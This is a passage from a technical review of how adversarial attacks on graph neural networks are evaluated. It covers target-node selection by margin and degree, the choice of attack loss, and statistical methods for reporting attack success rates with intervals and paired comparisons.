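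In the other two cases, the L¹D-RND baseline gained about one place against PNA. On PubMed with one change, adding the degree groups to the target set raised its success rate against PNA by 0.7 points, while every other attack's rate fell by 9.6 to 16.2 points.

The way L¹D-RND adds links may help explain why its results depend so much on the victim model. It connects the target to hubs, whose links carry little weight in a GCN, and it came last against the GCN on both target sets. PNA does not reduce the weight of hub links in this fixed way, and L¹D-RND beat all six published attacks against PNA on Cora with one change.

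Against defended models, L¹D-RND had the highest misclassification rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings on the three citation networks, ahead of attacks that take far more computation. Ngo and colleagues suggest that many defences are designed to counter the kind of change an optimised attack makes. They conclude that new attacks should have to beat a simple baseline. The choice of target set can affect that comparison, because changing the set can shift the measured success of a baseline and an optimised attack by different amounts.

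### Does the forty-node rule overstate success?

Ngo and colleagues argue that the Nettack rule underrepresents high-degree nodes, which are hard to attack, and that evaluations ignoring degree "systematically overstate" how effective attacks are and how fragile the models are.

Whether a success rate is too high depends on what it is meant to estimate. For the average correctly classified node, the right benchmark is the rate in the random group, which contains nodes of each degree roughly in proportion to their numbers and so consists mostly of nodes with few links. On PubMed, about 12 per cent of test nodes have more than ten links, so twenty random targets include two or three of them on average.

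The fifty-node set, by contrast, heavily overrepresents high-degree nodes. Cora has about 2,170 papers in an 80 per cent test split. The ten with the most links are less than half a per cent of these but 20 per cent of the targets. The ten lowest-degree targets make up another 20 per cent but represent a much larger part of the graph, because many papers have only one link. The code's tie-breaking method determines which of those papers enter the set.

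The Nettack set can still give the wrong rate for the average node, but the cause is its margin groups. If $h$, $l$ and $r$ are the rates in the high-margin, low-margin and random groups, the overall rate is

$$R_{40} = \frac{h+l}{4} + \frac{r}{2}$$

This exceeds $r$ only when $(h+l)/2$ exceeds $r$, so the rule overstates success when the two extreme groups together flip more often than random nodes, and understates it when they flip less often. Which of these happens can depend on the budget, as in the following example with invented rates.

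| Group or target set | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| High-margin nodes | 0% | 50% |
| Low-margin nodes | 95% | 100% |
| Random nodes | 35% | 85% |
| Lowest-degree nodes | 60% | 100% |
| Highest-degree nodes | 0% | 10% |
| **Nettack set (forty nodes)** | 41% | 80% |
| **Fifty-node set** | 38% | 69% |

With the small budget, the attack flips nearly all low-margin nodes but fails on most random ones, so the success rate on the Nettack set is six percentage points higher than the rate for the average node. With the large budget, the attack flips most random nodes, but the high-margin nodes lower the Nettack set's average, making its rate five points too low. The fifty-node set gives a closer estimate for the small budget, but its estimate for the large budget is 16 points too low.

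A lower success rate on the fifty-node set is therefore not evidence that the rate on Nettack's forty-node set was inflated. Showing inflation would require comparing Nettack's set with a large random sample under the same attack, budget and victim model, which the benchmark does not do.

The criticism is stronger for other questions. An operator of a social network may care most about accounts with thousands of followers. A success rate dominated by nodes with two or three links is almost useless for that purpose, and the operator needs the rate for the high-degree group alone. Someone who wants to know whether an attacker can find an easy victim needs the rates for low-degree and low-margin nodes. An evaluator can provide all of these rates from the fifty-node set by reporting each group separately. The overall average is not useful for either question, because few people would have a reason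 to give the ten best-connected nodes the same weight as ten random ones.

Attacking every node avoids the problem, if the attack takes little enough computation. *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (2018) attacked every node in Cora, with a budget of the node's degree plus three. The victim was a classifier built on node embeddings (numerical descriptions of nodes learned from the graph) rather than a GCN. On average, the attack caused 77.89 per cent of nodes to be misclassified, compared with 33.64 per cent for random changes. Low-degree nodes were again easier to attack, even though the budget grew with degree. Zügner and colleagues, using a similar budget, found only a slight difference between low- and high-degree nodes.

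The study sorts nodes into degree bins and gives a rate for each, so 77.89 per cent could be an average over nodes or over bins. An average over nodes would describe the whole graph, but in an average over bins, the few hubs in the last bin would count as much as the hundreds of papers in the first.

### Networks with more links

Ngo and colleagues also argue that real networks often have much higher average degrees than citation graphs. Researchers developed most attacks on small, sparse graphs such as Cora, where papers average about four links, and many of these attacks are too slow for larger graphs. Their weakness against well-connected nodes could therefore go unnoticed.

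The success rates by node degree on Cora show how large the effect might be. The average rate is 0.84 for degrees 1 to 3, 0.59 for degrees 4 to 7 and 0.37 for degrees 8 to 10. A sparse network could have 70, 25 and 5 per cent of its nodes in these three bands, and a denser one 10, 30 and 60 per cent. If the Cora rates carried over, attacks on randomly chosen targets would have a success rate of 0.75 on the sparse network and 0.48 on the denser one.

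This is mainly an objection to the choice of graphs. On a dense network, the random half of the Nettack set would be mostly well-connected nodes, so a separate degree criterion would be unnecessary. Adding Cora's ten best-connected papers to the targets is a poor substitute for testing on such a network, because those papers are unusual within Cora and may differ from ordinary nodes in a dense network in more than their degree.

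The benchmark's results also show that the rates do not simply carry over. Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages, has about 83 links per page. In the averaging model, one insertion flips a node of that degree only if $m/g$ is below 1/84, so it should flip almost no confident predictions. Yet with a single change, PR-BCD made a GCN misclassify 70 per cent of the Squirrel targets, more than twice its 32 per cent on Cora. On the same graph and model, FGA reached 62 per cent and Nettack only 2 per cent.

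Small margins may explain why so many predictions on Squirrel are so easy to flip. Linked pages there tend to belong to different classes, so a page's neighbours are often evidence against its true class, and even a correct prediction can have a margin close to zero. A high degree protects a node only when most of its links are evidence for the correct class.

OGB-arXiv is a second, milder counterexample. It has about 14 links per paper, almost four times as many as Cora, but with one change against a GCN, SGA flipped 37 per cent of its targets on OGB-arXiv and 26 per cent on Cora. Average degree can mislead here because a few heavily cited papers raise it, while many others have few links. Both results make it hard to predict an attack's success on a new network from the network's average degree alone.

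### Evidence on margin groups

Published results cover margin much less than degree. Zhu and colleagues found that margin helps predict which nodes flip, but did not report success rates for Nettack-style groups. Miller and colleagues tracked how quickly margins fell among high-margin and low-margin targets, though mainly to compare ways of choosing the training nodes.

*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) studies attacks that add fake nodes to the graph. Its target set is twenty times the size of Nettack's, with 200 nodes with the highest margins, 200 with the lowest and 400 random ones. These groups are large enough to compare precisely, but the paper reports only the average accuracy over all 800 targets, so a reader cannot tell whether an attack succeeded on confident predictions or mostly on uncertain ones. The paper also warns that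 accuracy on these targets before any attack may differ from accuracy on the whole test set.

This set also differs from the original even though it keeps the 1:1:2 proportions. Among 2,000 eligible nodes, the ten highest margins are the top 0.5 per cent, while the 200 highest are the top 10 per cent. The larger group includes nodes with less extreme margins, so its success rate is probably closer to that of the random group. On a graph with 100,000 eligible nodes, the 200 highest would be the top 0.2 per cent, a more extreme group than Nettack's ten on the smaller graph. Two studies can therefore use identical weights $w_g$ and still report different overall rates, because their groups contain different kinds of nodes.

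## Attacks that choose their victims by margin

In a global attack, the attacker rather than the evaluator chooses which nodes to target with the shared budget. Several attacks choose them by margin.

### Where a shared budget does the most damage

If the attacker wants to lower overall accuracy, every correct prediction that becomes wrong counts equally, whatever its margin was. The best plan is therefore to start with the nodes that need the fewest changes. The four example papers in the averaging model need 1, 3, 3 and 17 insertions. An attacker with eight insertions who gives two to each paper flips only one. Starting with the papers that need the fewest flips three and leaves one insertion unused. This attacker gains nothing by targeting a paper that the model already misclassifies, because it already counts as an error.

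*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt et al., 2021), which introduced PR-BCD, proves a version of this argument. The proof assumes that attacks on different nodes do not interfere, and that the number of changes needed to flip a node depends only on its margin and rises with it. Under these assumptions, the attacker flips the most nodes by attacking correctly classified nodes in order of increasing margin until the budget runs out.

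The second assumption leaves out degree. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026), which studies models pretrained for use on many graphs, gives the number of changes as $b = m/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is how much one change lowers the margin. The averaging model has the same form, with $\kappa = g/(d+1)$. In the paper's experiments, the margin term alone, summarised by accuracy on the clean graph, did not predict which tasks were easier to attack (rank correlation 0.01 over 21 cases).

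### Which nodes each loss function attacks

Accuracy changes in jumps, so it gives an attacker no useful gradient. Most global attacks instead maximise a smooth loss summed over all nodes. The slope of the loss at a node's margin determines how strongly that node influences which links the attack changes.

The table compares four losses, where $M$ is the margin in logits and $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. The last four columns give the size of each loss's slope at different margins, assuming two classes.

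| Loss | Formula for one node | $M=-3$ | $M=-0.1$ | $M=0.1$ | $M=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-\log p_y$ | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Carlini-Wagner | $\min(-M,\,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | $-\log p_y$ if correct, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Tanh margin | $\tanh(-M)$ | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is steepest at nodes that are already badly misclassified. The Carlini-Wagner loss gives those nodes no weight, but it weights all correctly classified nodes equally, although the confidently classified ones may need many more changes than the barely correct ones. The tanh margin puts nearly all its weight on nodes close to either side of the decision boundary.

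Geisler and colleagues checked which nodes the attacks chose. They first used a one-layer GCN on directed graphs, where each changed link affects exactly one node's prediction. On PubMed, an attack with cross-entropy as its loss and a budget of 1 per cent of the links used much of that budget on nodes with negative margins. In one test on Citeseer, the attacked nodes clustered tightly at a probability margin of −1, the lowest possible value. In some runs, the loss rose throughout the attack while accuracy fell briefly and then recovered almost to its clean level.

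With the Carlini-Wagner loss, the margins of the attacked nodes were distributed like those of correctly classified nodes in the clean graph. Classifiers are confident about most nodes in a citation network, so the attack used much of its budget on nodes whose predictions were hard to flip. With the tanh margin, the attacked nodes clustered near the decision boundary.

The pattern is less clear on undirected graphs, which most studies use. There, a new link changes the predictions at both its ends, and further layers spread the effect to other nodes. Attacks with cross-entropy and the tanh margin also hit confident nodes on these graphs. One likely reason is that a confident node from another class is a harmful neighbour for a low-margin node, so the attack links the two. The differences between the losses also shrink as the budget grows.

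The choice of loss still had a large effect on accuracy. The next table gives the accuracy of an undefended GCN on Cora ML, another version of the Cora network, after an attack that changed 5 per cent of the links. Accuracy on the clean graph was 82.7 per cent.

| Loss | Greedy attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.1% | 76.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 75.7% | 78.4% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 71.3% | 76.0% |
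| Tanh margin | 71.7% | 72.6% |

Under PGD, the tanh margin lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for cross-entropy. Masked cross-entropy was the best choice for the greedy attack but barely better than ordinary cross-entropy for PGD. Geisler and colleagues attribute this small gain to how PGD updates its weights. PGD gives every possible change a weight, raises the weights that increase the loss, and then lowers all of them to stay within the budget. Once a node is misclassified, masked cross-entropy stops raising the weights of the changes responsible, but PGD continues to lower them. The node is then classified correctly again, and its prediction can keep switching. The tanh margin still has a steep slope just beyond the boundary, so it pushes the node further past it, where the prediction is less likely to switch back.

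This ranking did not hold for every victim model. When Geisler and colleagues planned PGD attacks on the GCN and applied them to three defended models, cross-entropy did slightly more damage than the tanh margin at budgets of 5 per cent and above. A defended model's boundary may lie elsewhere, so pushing nodes far past the GCN's boundary is perhaps less wasteful than it seems.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*, found the same fault in poisoning attacks. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to $p_y$ has size $1/p_y$. In their two-class example, one change lowers the confidence of one node from 0.7 to 0.2 and leaves a second at 0.6. The first node is now misclassified, but its weight is 5 and the second node's is only 1.7, so the attack tends to keep using its budget on the first.

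Their attack, GraD, removes this weight by lowering $p_y$ itself. With two classes, $p_y$ equals $\frac{1}{2}(1+\tanh(M/2))$, so GraD's objective is essentially a tanh margin with a gentler curve. With 5 per cent of Cora's links changed, a retrained GCN was 71.4 per cent accurate after GraD and 75.8 per cent accurate after Zügner and Günnemann's 2019 global attack. GraD beat the best competing attack in 15 of 16 comparisons. Some of the gain may come instead from the different ways the two attacks compute their gradients.

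### How the Partial Graph Attack selects its targets

The Partial Graph Attack (PGA) of Zhu and colleagues lists its targets before it changes any links, whereas a loss function affects which nodes an attack targets only indirectly. PGA selects targets by margin and degree, the two properties that best predicted a flip in their analysis.

The attacker does not know the true classes of the unlabelled nodes and so cannot compute their margins. PGA uses the gap between the surrogate's two highest logits instead. If a paper's highest logits are 2.0 and 1.7, the gap is 0.3. The margin is also 0.3 if the first class is the true one, but −0.3 if the second is. A small gap can therefore mean either an easy target or a node that is already wrong. The selection has five steps:

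1. Train a surrogate GCN and compute the gap for every unlabelled node.
2. Discard the nodes with the smallest gaps, since these are the most likely to be misclassified already.
3. From the remaining nodes, select those whose degree is below a threshold.
4. From the same remaining nodes, select those whose gap is below a second threshold.
5. Attack only the nodes that passed both step 3 and step 4.

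Each threshold keeps the same share of nodes, and results changed little when Zhu and colleagues varied that share from 45 to 85 per cent. The targets therefore have fairly small gaps, but not the very smallest. Many nodes in Nettack's low-margin group would probably fail step 2.

PGA then looks for harmful link changes only around these targets. It considers nodes from each target's second most probable class when adding links, and nodes within a few steps of the target when removing them. It ranks the candidates by the gradient of a loss that combines the tanh margin with masked cross-entropy, and changes the top-ranked links until the budget runs out.

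The table shows the accuracy of a GCN with fixed parameters after attacks that changed 5 per cent of the links. GR-BCD, a greedy attack related to PR-BCD, was the strongest of the attacks on all nodes in these four tests.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Cora ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean graph) | 82.0% | 71.5% | 82.9% | 79.2% |
| GR-BCD, all nodes | 68.9% | 62.9% | 67.2% | 29.6% |
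| PGA, random targets | 70.0% | 63.4% | 67.4% | 44.6% |
| PGA, margin filter only | 67.6% | 63.4% | 63.9% | 33.0% |
| PGA, degree filter only | 68.3% | 61.6% | 63.8% | 30.7% |
| PGA, without step 2 | 68.8% | 62.3% | 64.2% | 31.0% |
| PGA, full selection | 66.3% | 61.1% | 62.6% | 30.0% |

Across five undefended models and four datasets, PGA lowered accuracy more than the best attack on all nodes in 19 of 20 cases, by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The exception was the GCN on PubMed. Against defended models, PGA did better in 17 of 20 cases, though often by less than a percentage point.

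PGA's advantage comes from how it selects targets. With random targets, it did less damage than GR-BCD on all four datasets. Degree was at least as useful as margin on three of the four, and on Citeseer the margin filter alone was no better than random choice. This fits the averaging model, in which a well-connected node is not necessarily easy to flip just because its margin is small.

The selected nodes were easy targets. When Zhu and colleagues attacked them one at a time, 229 of the 276 targets on Cora flipped after one change and the other 47 after two. On PubMed, 618 of 692 flipped within two changes. When they aimed the same shared budget at Cora nodes they considered robust, the GCN's accuracy fell only to 75.5 per cent instead of 66.3.

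### Later work on allocating the budget

*EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing a loss by searching on accuracy directly. Its attack is a genetic algorithm that starts with many random lists of link changes, applies each list to the graph and measures the classifier's accuracy. It keeps the most damaging lists, combines parts of them and randomly replaces some of the changes. Each replacement link must have at least one end at a targeted node that is still classified correctly, which keeps the search from using more changes on nodes that are already misclassified.

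On Cora ML, with a budget of 10 per cent of the links at the attacked nodes, EvA reduced a GCN's accuracy to 42.0 per cent, while PR-BCD reduced it to 58.5. A simpler genetic search that used cross-entropy reduced it only to 76.9 per cent. Replacing cross-entropy with accuracy in that search lowered the figure to 48.3, whereas adding only the rule about replacement links lowered it to 68.8, so most of EvA's improvement over the simpler search came from the objective. The objective does not explain all of EvA's lead over PR-BCD, which already uses the tanh margin. Akhondzadeh and colleagues suggest that their search escapes poor solutions in which PR-BCD gets stuck.

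They also retested PGA and got less favourable results than Zhu and colleagues reported. At the 10 per cent budget, PGA left the GCN's accuracy at 64.6 per cent, six points higher than PR-BCD did. The gap grew from 3.8 points at a budget of 2 per cent to 10.4 at 20 per cent. PGA may run out of useful targets as the budget grows, because it chooses only from a list drawn up in advance. Unlike in the original experiments, the victim in the retest trained without seeing the test nodes, so PGA's original lead may depend on the set-up.

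Some attacks fall between targeted and global attacks. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) studies gangs that add fake nodes to hide a fixed set of their members from a fraud detector. The members share one budget, which rises with their degrees but is adjusted for shared neighbours. The attacker can choose how to divide the budget but cannot replace a difficult target with an easier one.

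Some allocation rules do not use margins. Mafi and colleagues derived an optimal attack on features that changes node $i$ in proportion to $\sqrt{d_i+1}$, so a node with 99 links gets a change five times as large as one with three. This rule makes larger changes at well-connected nodes because their features reach many other nodes, whereas PGA avoids such nodes as targets because they are hard to flip.

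### When the loss rises but the errors do not

In *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Ma, Ding and Mei (2020) also had to choose which nodes to change. Their attacker sees the graph but not the model's parameters or predictions, can alter the features of only 1 per cent of the nodes, and has no access to the best-connected nodes. The attack adds the same small change to the features of every chosen node.

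To choose nodes without querying the model, Ma and colleagues use an importance score based on random walks:

$$I_i = \sum_j [P^L]_{ji}$$

Here $[P^L]_{ji}$ is the probability that a walk of $L$ steps from node $j$ ends at node $i$. A node scores highly if walks from many other nodes end there. Under simplifying assumptions, Ma and colleagues proved that the expected increase in the loss from a small change at node $i$ is proportional to this score.

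As predicted, when a GCN was attacked on Citeseer, the loss rose almost linearly with the strength of the changes, but the fall in accuracy soon levelled off. In the main experiments, where the attack could not use the top 30 per cent of nodes by degree, choosing nodes by the score left accuracy at 72.9 per cent, compared with 72.6 for random nodes and 75.1 without an attack. Against a seven-layer network on Cora, choosing by the score was much less effective than choosing at random, leaving accuracy at 79.3 per cent compared with 70.7.

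Their explanation is that high-scoring nodes often influence the same neighbours. Suppose changing either node A or node B flips the same ten papers, and changing node C flips six others. A and B have the two highest scores, but changing both flips only ten papers, while changing A and C flips sixteen. Changing B after A raises the loss on the same ten papers without causing any new errors.

Ma and colleagues corrected the score with a greedy procedure. After choosing a node, the procedure rules out that node's neighbours and stops counting the papers that the node probably flips. With strong changes on Citeseer, the corrected score raised the loss the least of all the methods but lowered accuracy the most. In the main experiments, it reduced the GCN's accuracy to 67.8 per cent and the seven-layer network's accuracy on Cora to 59.1 per cent.

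Geisler and colleagues consider this finding largely unrelated to theirs. Ma and colleagues change features and ask how to spread the altered nodes over the graph, whereas Geisler and colleagues change links and show that cross-entropy favours nodes that were misclassified from the start. They also point out that the "Carlini-Wagner" loss in the 2020 paper is the plain margin loss, $-M$, which has no cap at zero and so keeps growing after a node is misclassified. The causes differ, but in both cases the loss rewards further damage to nodes that are already misclassified.

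### What a self-chosen victim says about other nodes

PGA lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora from 82.0 to 66.3 per cent, so about a fifth of the correct predictions became wrong. The attack concentrated on papers with few links and small margins, so their risk was much higher than this average, while the risk for well-connected papers with large margins was much lower. The average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a particular account or paper.

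Nodes that keep their class after a global attack are not necessarily robust, because the attacker may have used none of the budget on them. In the EvA experiments on Cora ML, 42 per cent of the test predictions were still correct after the global attack, whose budget allowed roughly one change for every two test nodes. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues attacked nodes separately with up to ten changes each, EvA failed on only two nodes.

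## Deciding how many targets to use and what to report

How many targets an evaluation needs depends on which rate the evaluator wants to estimate and how precisely.

### What each group can estimate

In the Nettack set, only the random group estimates the success rate over all correctly classified test nodes. The other two groups show how well the attack works on the nodes with the highest and lowest margins.

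Reweighting doesn't change this. On Cora, each extreme group makes up ten of about 1,910 eligible nodes, or 0.5 per cent. If the attack flips all the low-margin targets, none of the high-margin ones and 40 per cent of the random ones, the correctly weighted rate is 40.1 per cent. The twenty extreme targets therefore move the estimate by 0.1 percentage points, although they take half of the computation.

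### Sampling from bands that cover every node

An evaluator who wants both an overall rate and a picture of how difficulty varies can divide all the eligible nodes into bands by margin or degree, then draw targets at random within each band. If band $b$ has $N_b$ of the $N$ eligible nodes, and the attack flips $s_b$ of the $n_b$ targets drawn from it, the estimated overall rate is

$$\hat{R} = \sum_b \frac{N_b}{N}\,\frac{s_b}{n_b}$$

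Each margin band's weight is its share of the graph, not its share of the target set. The example below uses invented results for four bands with ten targets each.

| Margin | Eligible nodes | Targets | Flipped | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 190 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 290 | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 480 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Above 0.75 | 950 | 10 | 1 | 10% |

The attack flipped 21 of the 40 targets, or 53 per cent, but the weighted estimate is 35 per cent because half of the eligible nodes are in the hardest band.

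The standard error, which measures the typical sampling error of the estimate, is approximately

$$\sqrt{\sum_b \left(\frac{N_b}{N}\right)^2 \frac{r_b(1-r_b)}{n_b}}$$

where $r_b$ is the rate in band $b$. If the rates in the example are the true ones, five ways of using forty attacks compare as follows.

| Design | Targets per band | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack set, random group only | none (20 random) | 10.6 points |
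| Simple random sample | none (40 random) | 7.5 points |
| Equal numbers | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 6.6 points |
| In proportion to band size | 4, 6, 10, 20 | 6.0 points |
| Neyman allocation | 3, 8, 13, 16 | 5.9 points |

Neyman allocation takes more targets from bands that are large or whose rate is close to 50 per cent, since individual results vary most near that rate. It barely improves on proportional allocation here, and it requires a good guess of the rates in advance. Taking the same number of targets from each band gives a slightly worse overall estimate but better estimates for the small bands.

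*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) tested these designs on a related problem, estimating an image classifier's accuracy from a small number of labelled images. Proportional allocation never did worse than simple random sampling. It cut the mean squared error about tenfold on some datasets and made no difference on others. Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than simple random sampling because it relied on poor guesses.

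They also found that grouping images by the predicted chance of a correct answer produced the best bands, especially when a more accurate second model made the prediction. For an attack, the equivalent is the predicted chance of a flip. The averaging model suggests ranking nodes by $(d+1)m$, which combines degree and margin, although nobody appears to have tested this as a basis for sampling.

An evaluator who has already drawn a simple random sample can still use such predictions, through the difference estimator. Suppose a fast attack flips 45 per cent of all eligible nodes. On twenty random targets it flips ten, while a slower attack flips twelve. The slower attack's success rate is ten percentage points higher on the sample, so its estimated rate over all eligible nodes is 45 + 10 = 55 per cent. This helps only if the fast attack's successes predict the slower one's well. In Fogliato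 and colleagues' tests, the method sometimes did much worse than a plain average when the predictions were poorly calibrated.

### How precise a rate from a few targets can be

The usual 95 per cent interval for a rate $\hat{p}$ from $n$ targets is $\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$. It fails for small groups. If an attack flips none of ten targets, the interval runs from zero to zero, as if the evaluator had proved that the attack never works. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With $z = 1.96$, it is

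$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Flipped | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.00 to 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.28 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.02 to 0.58 | 0.11 to 0.60 |
| 6 of 20 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.15 to 0.52 |
| 15 of 50 | 0.17 to 0.43 | 0.19 to 0.44 |
| 60 of 200 | 0.24 to 0.36 | 0.24 to 0.37 |

Three successes in ten could therefore come from an attack that usually fails or one that usually works. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested several kinds of interval on 80,000 simulated test results with 3 to 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95 per cent interval contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also contained it too rarely. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones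 came close to their stated level at every size. SciPy's `binomtest(3, 10).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` computes the Wilson interval for three successes in ten.

When the rate is near 50 per cent, a random sample of about 100 targets gives an interval of roughly plus or minus ten points, and a sample of about 400 gives plus or minus five.

The interval means something slightly different for the extreme groups. The ten highest-margin nodes are all the nodes that fit that description on a given split, not a sample of them, so their interval is only a rough guide to what would happen with similar nodes, for example on another split.

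The Wilson formula does not apply to a weighted estimate from several bands. The simplest interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 22 to 47 per cent for the example with ten targets per band. This is rough with so few targets, and a band with no successes adds nothing to the standard error. An alternative, following Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method, is to draw many plausible rates for each band from a beta distribution with parameters $1+s_b$ and $1+n_b-s_b$, combine them using the band weights, and take the middle 95 per cent of the totals.

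### Why repeated runs add less than their number suggests

Twenty targets with ten retrained victims each give 200 results, but these are not 200 independent tests of the attack, because a node that is easy to flip will probably flip in most of its ten runs.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out the effect for language models that answer each test question several times (this is a different Miller from the one who compared training sets). The variance of the average has two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the randomness of the answers. Repeating each question $K$ times divides only the second part by $K$. For attacks, the nodes take the place of questions:

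$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{E[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a node's chance of flipping, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its result between runs. If these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first part is 1/12 and the second is 1/6. Ten runs on each of twenty nodes are then as informative as single runs on fifty nodes, and even unlimited runs on the same twenty would be only as informative as single runs on sixty. If half of the 200 results are successes, treating them as independent gives an interval of 43 to 57 per cent, whereas single runs on fifty nodes would give 37 to 63 per cent.

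So computation is usually better used on more nodes than on more runs per node. Under the same assumption, retraining 400 models gives a standard error of 5 points with 40 nodes and ten runs each, but 2.5 points with 400 nodes and one run each. But the second design needs ten times as many attack searches, and one run per node can't show whether a particular node flips reliably.

To get a valid confidence interval from repeated runs, the evaluator can average the results for each node and then treat the nodes as the sample. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between related results. On one reading test with several questions per passage, they were three times as large as standard errors that treated the questions as independent. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors still gave intervals that were too narrow when samples were small.

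Using different seeds on one split also misses the variation between splits. In *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018) trained node classifiers on 100 random splits with 20 sets of starting weights for each. On PubMed, the GCN's clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.9 points over all these runs, but 0.5 points on the standard split. Its average accuracy was 79.0 per cent on the standard split and 69.5 per cent on another split of the same size. The best of the four models on both Cora and Citeseer also changed, from a graph attention network on the standard split to the GCN on the other split. These figures are for accuracy without an attack, but an attack's success depends on the same trained models.

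Different splits can select the same targets. In five draws of the Nettack set on Cora, the 100 random picks would include about 98 different papers. The highest- and lowest-margin groups overlap much more. If every surrogate ranked the papers in the same order, about eight of the ten highest-margin papers on one split would be selected again on the next, since each test set contains 80 per cent of all papers.

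A simple check is to compute one rate per split and look at the spread. If the random groups on five splits give rates of 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 per cent, the mean is 40 per cent and the standard error is 3.5 points. With only five values, the multiplier for a 95 per cent interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the interval is 30 to 50 per cent. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger because the splits share most of their nodes.

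### Comparing methods on the same targets

Suppose attack A flips 18 of 40 targets and attack B flips 24. If each attack had its own random targets, the 95 per cent interval for B's 15-point lead would run from −7 to 37 points. If a single attack with a true success rate of 50 per cent were run on two separate random samples of 40 targets, the numbers flipped would differ by six or more about one time in five.

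Now suppose that both attacks had the same forty targets, with these results:

| | B flips the target | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A flips the target | 18 | 0 |
| A fails | 6 | 16 |

The 34 targets on which the attacks agree do not help show which attack is stronger. Only B succeeded on the other six. If the attacks were equally strong, each would have an even chance of being the one that succeeded on each of these six targets, and the probability of a result this one-sided would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 per cent. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The interval for B's lead also narrows, to between 4 and 26 points.

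Both designs have the same overall rates of 45 and 60 per cent, and a reader can't run the paired test from those rates alone. A study should therefore publish the result for each target, or at least the four counts in the table. If each target has several runs, the evaluator can average each attack's runs on that target and then compare the averages target by target. Comparing seven attacks with one another means testing 21 pairs, so at the 5 per cent level about one pair should appear to differ even if all seven attacks are equally strong.

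Comparisons of defences also need equal tuning. When Shchur and colleagues gave every model the same training procedure and the same search for settings, the plain GCN had the best average rank. For GIB, Wu and colleagues tried up to four combinations of two settings in each experiment and reported the best result. If researchers choose settings by their results on the attacked targets, the reported rate for the chosen setting will be too favourable. With four equally good settings and independent errors of three points, the best-scoring one would look about three points better than it is.

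### A reporting procedure

Ngo and colleagues call for tuning the victim model, using several public random splits, choosing structurally varied targets, and including both defended and undefended models. The steps below add the details readers need to interpret the rates.

1. State the question. An estimate for the average node needs a random sample or bands that cover the graph, while a question about hubs needs only hubs.
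2. Name the model that ranked the nodes, how many times it was trained, and whether the margins are in logits or probabilities.
3. Say which models had to classify a node correctly before it could become a target, and how many test nodes passed.
4. Give the number of targets and the number of eligible nodes in each group. Without the second number, nobody can calculate the weights.
5. Give the budget rule, the kinds of change it covers, and whether the attack stops at the first flip.
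6. Report the clean baseline on the same targets. For poisoning, retrain on the clean graph as often as on the altered one.
7. Report the rate for each group with its interval, and an overall rate only if the design supports one.
8. Publish the node lists, splits, seeds and individual results.

For one split with the Nettack groups, the main results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

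| Group | Targets | Wrong before attack | Wrong after attack | Rate after attack (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-margin | 10 | 0 | 3 | 30% (11 to 60) |
| Low-margin | 10 | 2 | 10 | 100% (72 to 100) |
| Random | 20 | 1 | 8 | 40% (22 to 61) |

The lists of target nodes matter even when the splits are public. Ngo and colleagues release their splits and settings, but their targets depend on a victim model that is retrained for each run, so a small difference in training can change which nodes they attack.

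Individual results also let a reader see unusual runs that averages and standard deviations can hide. In Shchur and colleagues' tests on a network of Amazon products, the graph attention network had an average accuracy of 85.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 20.3. Its median accuracy was close to that of the other graph networks, but its accuracy fell below 40 per cent in 138 of 2,000 runs.

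### Common errors and how to spot them

| Error | Sign in the results table |
|---|---|
| Pooling the three groups | One rate for all forty targets |
| Leaving out the clean baseline | No column for a budget of zero |
| Counting repeated runs as extra targets | Very narrow intervals from a few dozen nodes |
| Varying only the seed | A small ± and a single split |
| Using different targets for each attack | The same victim has a different clean rate beside each attack |
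| Changing the pool of nodes with the budget | The clean rate changes from one budget to the next |
| Confusing accuracy with misclassification | The "success rate" falls as the budget grows |
| Mixing units | Rates in per cent beside a ± far below one point |
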